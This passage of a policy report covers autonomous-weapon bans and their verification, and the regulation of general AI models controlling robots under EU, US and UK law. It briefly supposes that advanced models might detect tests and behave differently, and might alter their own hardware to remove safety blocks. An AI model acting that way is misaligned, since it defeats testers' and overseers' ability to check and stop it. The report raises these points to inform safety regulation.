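| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Allowed within limits | Allowed |
| Drone that hunts radars | Allowed within limits | Allowed |
| Drone that hunts tanks in a town | Limits would probably rule it out | Depends on how well it works and who is nearby |
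| Drone that hunts soldiers | Prohibited | Allowed if it can recognise civilians and surrender |
| Weapon that goes on learning after launch, so nobody knows what it will attack | Prohibited | Probably prohibited, because nobody can aim it |

Drones that hunt soldiers are the main point of disagreement. Supporters of a ban argue that no machine can reliably recognise surrender, and some also think it wrong for software to decide that a person should die, even if it never makes a mistake. Opponents reply that a more discriminating weapon might one day spare civilians whom a frightened soldier would shoot. Current evidence favours the supporters on reliability. Marines fooled a robot with a cardboard box when it only had to detect people, which is much easier than judging their intentions.

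The proposed ban on targeting people would still allow a drone that attacks tanks and kills their crews, because its software looks for a vehicle. The same drone could attack pickup trucks, which soldiers and farmers both drive. The limits on regulated weapons would therefore have to cover the kinds of object a weapon may look for as well as the area it searches.

### Could anyone check?

Arms inspectors prefer to count things that are hard to hide or change, such as missile silos and bombers. Autonomy is mostly software, so an update may allow a drone that needed a pilot to choose its own targets, with no visible change to the outside. The Altius drone can already operate either way.

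Random inspections lose most of their value for the same reason. If 1% of the drones in a large fleet broke the rules, inspecting 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. But a clean result would remain informative only until the next update, rather than for months as it would with missiles.

Inspectors might instead check the software with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. They would approve one version, record its hash and later confirm that drones still carried that version. But a country would first have to show foreigners how its weapons choose targets, which would help them design decoys. A doctored drone could also report the approved hash while running other software. Even if the hash is genuine, a match shows only that the software hasn't changed. If the approved version has a setting for full autonomy,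 the drone would pass whether or not anyone had used that setting.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed in 2013 to check attacks rather than machines. For every strike, the weapon's owner would store the video and the operator's commands, and give an international body only a hash of the file, which would reveal nothing about the operation. If somebody later questioned the strike, the owner would hand over the file, and investigators could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

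This is a clever answer to the problem of secrecy, and it could work after a strike that left witnesses or wreckage, but it wouldn't reveal attacks that nobody noticed. A government could also fake the operator's part in the recording before computing the hash. Even a real recording might show a person approving targets every six seconds, and investigators couldn't tell from that whether he had thought about them.

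Another approach is to build a lock into the weapon so that it can't fire without a coded signal from its operator. Nuclear weapons have locks of this kind. But an army that expects its signals to be jammed has a reason to remove the lock, and it could do so in a workshop after the inspectors leave.

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggested in 2022 that AI agreements could limit things outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's physical features or its behaviour. Countries might agree to keep armed drones a certain distance from a border or to limit how many they own. They could use satellites and radar to check compliance at least roughly, without access to any software. But the rules would also restrict remotely piloted drones, so armies would give up weapons that no one had wanted to ban.

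Battlefield evidence can suggest that a drone selected its own target, but it may not prove it. Engineers who take apart a captured drone can find a powerful computer and target-recognition software, and radio monitors can tell whether it was receiving signals when it struck. But a semi-autonomous drone whose pilot selected a tank just before losing contact would look much the same. The legal difference between the two depends on whether a person selected the target, which would have happened before the strike and away from the drone.

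Some arms treaties have worked without inspections. Countries have largely respected the ban on blinding lasers, probably because such lasers offered little advantage. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections either, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it. Autonomous weapons look more like biological weapons in this respect, because a drone that keeps working under jamming gives a large advantage to an army whose other drones fail.

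Partial checks could still help slow the race between rivals, and records are a sensible place to begin. If Congress passed the Senate committee's requirement to keep target data and selection logic, American forces would already be storing much of what Gubrud and Altmann's scheme needs. They could submit the hashes without waiting for Russia to agree.

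## How could connections to civilian machines be limited?

Governments already regulate robots, medical devices and power stations, but few of their rules deal with a general AI model controlling one. A company that connects such a model to a warehouse robot usually needs no permission for the connection, but it has to make the finished machine safe and may have to pay if the machine hurts someone. Researchers have proposed tighter limits, from short lists of permitted commands to outright bans.

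### Rules in Europe, America and Britain

The European Union has the most detailed rules, though several don't apply yet. Its AI Act of 2024 puts the heaviest duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, who must test them, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. But the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, so the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the act, postponed these duties.

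| EU rule | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Injuries from defective products, including software | To products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Most robots and other machines | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Safety software for electricity, gas and water supplies, among other things | From 2 December 2027 |
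| AI Act, high-risk products | AI in medical devices, lifts and some other regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements for machinery | Safety software in robots and other machines | By 2 August 2028, once the European Commission has written them |

The last row is included because the Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German workplace-safety body, describes this as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time. The European Parliament had also wanted to exempt medical devices, toys and connected devices. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that Parliament argued these products were already heavily regulated and that a second set of rules would add cost.

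Until the Commission's requirements apply, robots will have no binding equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk duties. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an article from the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a man stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Makers must still assess their machines' risks. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises them to use current technical standards until official ones for the new rules exist, and to keep up with the latest science to avoid liability.

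The AI Act treats software that helps run the electricity supply as high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The Omnibus excludes software meant solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience from that category, but lawyers at Covington explain on LexBlog that the exclusion doesn't apply if a failure could endanger health or safety. A model that shuts down an overheating boiler in a power station would therefore be a safety component. A model that adjusts the same boiler to save fuel would be one only if its mistakes could hurt someone, and its maker would normally be the first to judge whether they could.

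Automated laboratories may fall outside much of this regulation. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the Machinery Regulation exempts machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. Laws on dangerous chemicals and germs still apply, but they mostly govern what a laboratory may handle and how, rather than whether a person or a model picks the next experiment.

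The United States has no general law on AI in machines, so agencies regulate it sector by sector. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates drones, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear plants. The same model could face a long review in a surgical robot and none in a robot that carries hospital laundry. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a framework for managing AI risks, but companies don't have to follow it. Perlo and colleagues think it could be a starting point for safety certification across agencies.

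Britain also relies mainly on existing regulators and on machinery law that predates these models. Its most original contribution is the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes a named company responsible for a car while it drives itself. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### Between the factory robot and the driverless car

Perlo and colleagues find that neither of the two best-developed sets of rules fits a general-purpose robot. Rules for factory robots assume a known task in a known place, so an engineer can work out how far the arm reaches and fence it off. Rules for driverless cars allow for a machine that makes its own decisions, but they assume it stays on roads. A care robot has an arm, makes its own decisions and moves about as freely as its owner, including in rooms such as bedrooms where it can't be fenced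 off.

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires that a machine not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This is easy to apply to a welding arm but much harder to apply to a robot sold to do whatever its owner asks, unless a task can be defined as broadly as "housework".

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a laboratory for robot safety research, also point out that a car is safest when it touches nothing, but a robot that washes or dresses someone has to touch them. Standards that aim to prevent forceful collisions give little guidance on how to do this well.

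It is also unclear who would check such a robot. Perlo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect consumer product testing laboratories to do it, as they are used to examining things like materials and locking mechanisms. Technical standards partly address the problem. One international standard already covers service robots, and in May 2025 the International Organization for Standardization announced plans for another on humanoids. But companies generally don't have to follow these standards unless a law or a customer's contract requires it.

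### One injury, three companies

Suppose one company trains a general model, another puts it in a wheeled robot with an arm, and a third installs the robot in a hospital to deliver meals. A drip stand is blocking the corridor. The model classifies it as abandoned equipment, and the robot's arm gently pushes it aside. The stand is connected to a patient sitting round the corner, and the push tears the tube out of her arm.

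No part of the robot broke, and the arm used very little force. Each company could have found the problem, but with a different test:

| Company | What it could have tested | What it probably didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Whether the model understands that a drip stand may be attached to someone | Which robots would use the model |
| Robot maker | Whether the robot's camera can see a thin tube in dim light | How this hospital arranges its corridors |
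| Installer | How the robot behaves on this ward at night | Which objects the model tends to misjudge |

The installer had the easiest remedy, which was to deny the robot permission to move other objects, since it didn't need that permission to deliver meals. But the installer would have been more likely to think of this if the model company had warned it about drip stands.

The Omnibus strengthens the duty to pass on such warnings. According to LexBlog, if a firm turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original company must tell that firm about known limitations and failure modes and give it enough access to run tests. A written agreement must also cover any AI model supplied for a high-risk system. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

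These duties belong to the part of the AI Act that no longer applies directly to machinery. The Omnibus lists the provisions that the Commission's new machinery requirements must reflect, and the duties to share information are not on the list. The robot maker's right to test access may therefore depend on whether the robot counts as a medical device or just as a machine. Either way, makers of general-purpose models must give firms that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations, though this is a poor substitute for testing.

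Under the new Product Liability Directive, the patient has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once she has shown that one is likely. She could claim the full amount from the robot maker, or from the model company if a fault in its model made the robot defective. The installer would face the same liability if it had substantially modified the robot. To claim from the hospital, or from an installer that hadn't substantially modified the robot, she would have to show carelessness.

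In most EU countries, a maker can escape this liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A list of known failure modes would be strong evidence for the patient, so companies have a reason not to look for failures. The fines for withholding information and the risk of losing a negligence case give them reasons to look.

Outside the EU, her position would be less certain. In the US, patients sue under state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Britain's main product-liability law, from 1987, is also unclear on this.

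Perlo and colleagues suggest borrowing from Britain's law on driverless cars and naming a company in advance to be responsible for a robot. Liu instead wants to assign responsibility to whichever company controls the relevant part of the system. The two ideas can be combined. The named company would compensate the patient promptly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, provided the robot had recorded what its camera captured and which command the model gave.

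### Six proposed limits

Perlo and colleagues would require a robot to pass safety tests and obtain a certificate before public use, with stricter tests for a driverless limousine than for a toy. Its maker would publish a "model card" describing the robot's training, the places it was designed to work and its safety test scores. The law could then confine the robot to those places. It could also require the robot to broadcast its identity, as American drones must, so that outsiders could tell if it left them.

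A model's abilities depend on the robot it controls, so a regulator can infer little about its safety in one robot from a certificate for another. Goemans and colleagues argue that several companies in the supply chain must cooperate to manage the resulting risks. Testing the model again in each robot would help, but could require an enormous number of tests. If ten models can each run forty kinds of robot, and each model gets four updates a year, regulators would need 1,600 tests annually. Testing each combination for 30,000 hours, enough to be fairly confident that serious failures occur less than once in 10,000 hours, would take 48 million robot-hours. Regulators would have to reserve full tests for major changes and accept short ones for the rest. Alt and colleagues also want tests on real robots, because they expect advanced models to recognise a simulation as a test and behave differently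 in it.

Restricting a model to listed commands applies the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this computer security principle, each program gets only the access its job requires. The meal robot could have commands for driving, stopping and handing over a tray, but none for moving furniture. This protects people only if the commands are narrow. A single command such as "move the gripper to this position" permits almost anything an arm can do. Vision-language-action models work with commands of this kind, so they need additional checks on each movement.

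Feng and colleagues want hardware that can block unsafe commands independently of the model. Alt and colleagues warn that a sufficiently skilled robot might alter its own hardware and remove these safeguards. Current robots struggle with much simpler jobs and are unlikely to manage this soon, but the possibility is a good reason to keep robots away from the workshops where people service them.

Accident records would help with all the other limits. Perlo and colleagues want robots to carry "black boxes" that store sensor data, and if possible the model's reasoning, from the minutes before an accident. They complain that the Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep safety data for a year while the AI Act says at least six months, although a maker could satisfy both by keeping everything for a year. Liu also proposes regular reports on where robots work and which tasks they do. Regulators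 could compare these with accident reports to calculate a failure rate. The main drawback is privacy, since a hospital robot's black box would contain video of patients.

The strictest proposal is to keep advanced models out of some places. Perlo and colleagues ask governments to consider whether any areas should be off limits to embodied AI, and suggest they could prohibit it where no person could intervene. The control-engineering argument against adding actuators to systems nobody fully understands would support such a ban for power grids and nuclear plants, where one fault can set off others.

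Four questions help compare these limits. Can a regulator define the connection it wants to control? Can an outsider observe it? Can people undo it once they rely on it? What would they lose without it?

| Limit | Can a regulator define it? | Can an outsider observe it? | Does it help people undo the connection? | What would people lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before connection | Yes for robots on sale, less so for software that owners add | Yes, through certificates and spot checks | Yes, by preventing reliance before approval | Months of use, and some small makers |
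| Fresh tests for each body | Yes, if the rule defines a major change | Partly, because auditors need the robot and the test results | Yes, if failing keeps the old version in use | Faster updates |
| Listed commands | Yes, if the commands are narrow | Only with access to the software or its logs | Yes, because the owner can delete one command and keep the rest | Much of a general model's flexibility |
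| Independent stop | Yes | Yes, by triggering it | Only briefly, because the work stops too | Very little |
| Incident reporting | Yes for injuries, less so for near misses | Partly, by comparing reports with hospital records | No, but it shows when to try | Some privacy |
| Ban for certain infrastructure | Only for direct control | With inspections inside the plant | Yes, by preventing reliance altogether | Whatever the model does better than present controls |

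### What counts as a connection?

The biggest weakness of bans is the difficulty of defining what they cover. Suppose a government prohibits general models from operating the switches of a power grid. A model could still recommend which switches to open while a tired operator approves every suggestion. Alt and colleagues' definition of physical AI leaves out systems that act through people, so a ban based on it would miss this arrangement. A company could also ask a model to write the grid's control program, much as Claude wrote software for a robot dog in Anthropic's experiment, then disconnect the model and let the program operate the switches.

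A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. It could forbid any network path that carries a general model's output to a switch without first passing through conventional software that enforces fixed limits. Inspectors could trace the cables and test the software. They couldn't stop operators from trusting a model's advice too much, but they could require the plant to review any program a model had written as carefully as one from an outside contractor.

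### Switching off what people rely on

A connection may take a long time to undo, even if it was easy to make. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet of robots may require visits to warehouses, hospitals and homes. If a maker has 10,000 robots at 2,000 sites and 50 technicians who each visit four sites a day, the job takes ten working days. A permanent network link would let the maker stop every robot at once, but a hacker who broke into it could do the same or worse.

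Even after a quick shutdown, someone still has to do the machines' work. A hospital that has used delivery robots for five years may have no porters left, and it may have rebuilt its storerooms with shelves that people can't easily reach. Alt and colleagues compare this to cities built around cars, which planners struggle to change decades later. They also note that people lose practical knowledge of a job once machines take it over. A hospital could run one night a month without robots to check whether it still had enough staff who knew what to do. The exercise would be expensive, and managers would be tempted to drop it after a few years without trouble.

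### The cost of waiting

Broad limits could also delay machines that would prevent injuries. Waymo's record suggests that each year without driverless cars means more deaths, or at least more serious injuries, and robots could spare workers from entering toxic tanks. Alt and colleagues expect robots to give elderly and disabled people more independence. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Europe already overregulates AI and demands too much of high-risk systems. She regards the Omnibus as mostly cosmetic because it gave more time without fixing the rules themselves.

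The strength of this objection depends on the length of the delay. Suppose a patient-lifting robot would prevent 200 back injuries a year among nurses, but might have a hidden fault that would injure 1,000 patients before anyone corrected it. During a two-year approval process, nurses would suffer 400 back injuries that the robot could have prevented. If the process is certain to find the fault and all injuries count equally, it is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 40%. An equally thorough three-month test would leave 50 injuries unprevented and be worthwhile above 5%. The objection is therefore strong against slow approval but weak against stop buttons or accident reports, which need not cause long delays.

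Liu replies that the greater danger is "governance lag", the gap between how fast robots spread and how fast public institutions notice and respond. Liu divides it into delays in seeing what robots are doing, in acting on that knowledge, and in getting help to the people who lose out. For example, robots might take over the carrying in a warehouse while the same people keep picking and packing. Employment figures would not change, even if the workers had lost hours or control over their pace. Liu calls the lag a risk multiplier because it lets many kinds of harm become entrenched before anyone deals with them.

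The argument draws on the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects and hardest to change once they are obvious. The argument is most persuasive where reliance is hard to reverse, as in the hospital without porters. But Liu is mainly concerned with jobs and the distribution of wealth rather than injuries. Nobody can say how large the lag is, because there is little data on how many general-purpose robots are at work. Liu concedes that the work of installing robots may slow their spread, which would give regulators more time. For now, the argument supports compulsory reporting better than it supports a ban.

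Some critics also say that AI changes too quickly for legislation to keep up. Social Europe answers that this is a reason to make laws easier to update, not to leave safety unregulated. The EU has much room to improve its timetable, since the AI Act's duties for high-risk products will take effect four years after its adoption. Even then, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before August 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting those duties, unless it significantly changes the design. That gives companies a reason to launch early, and perhaps to put off safety improvements that would count as a significant change.
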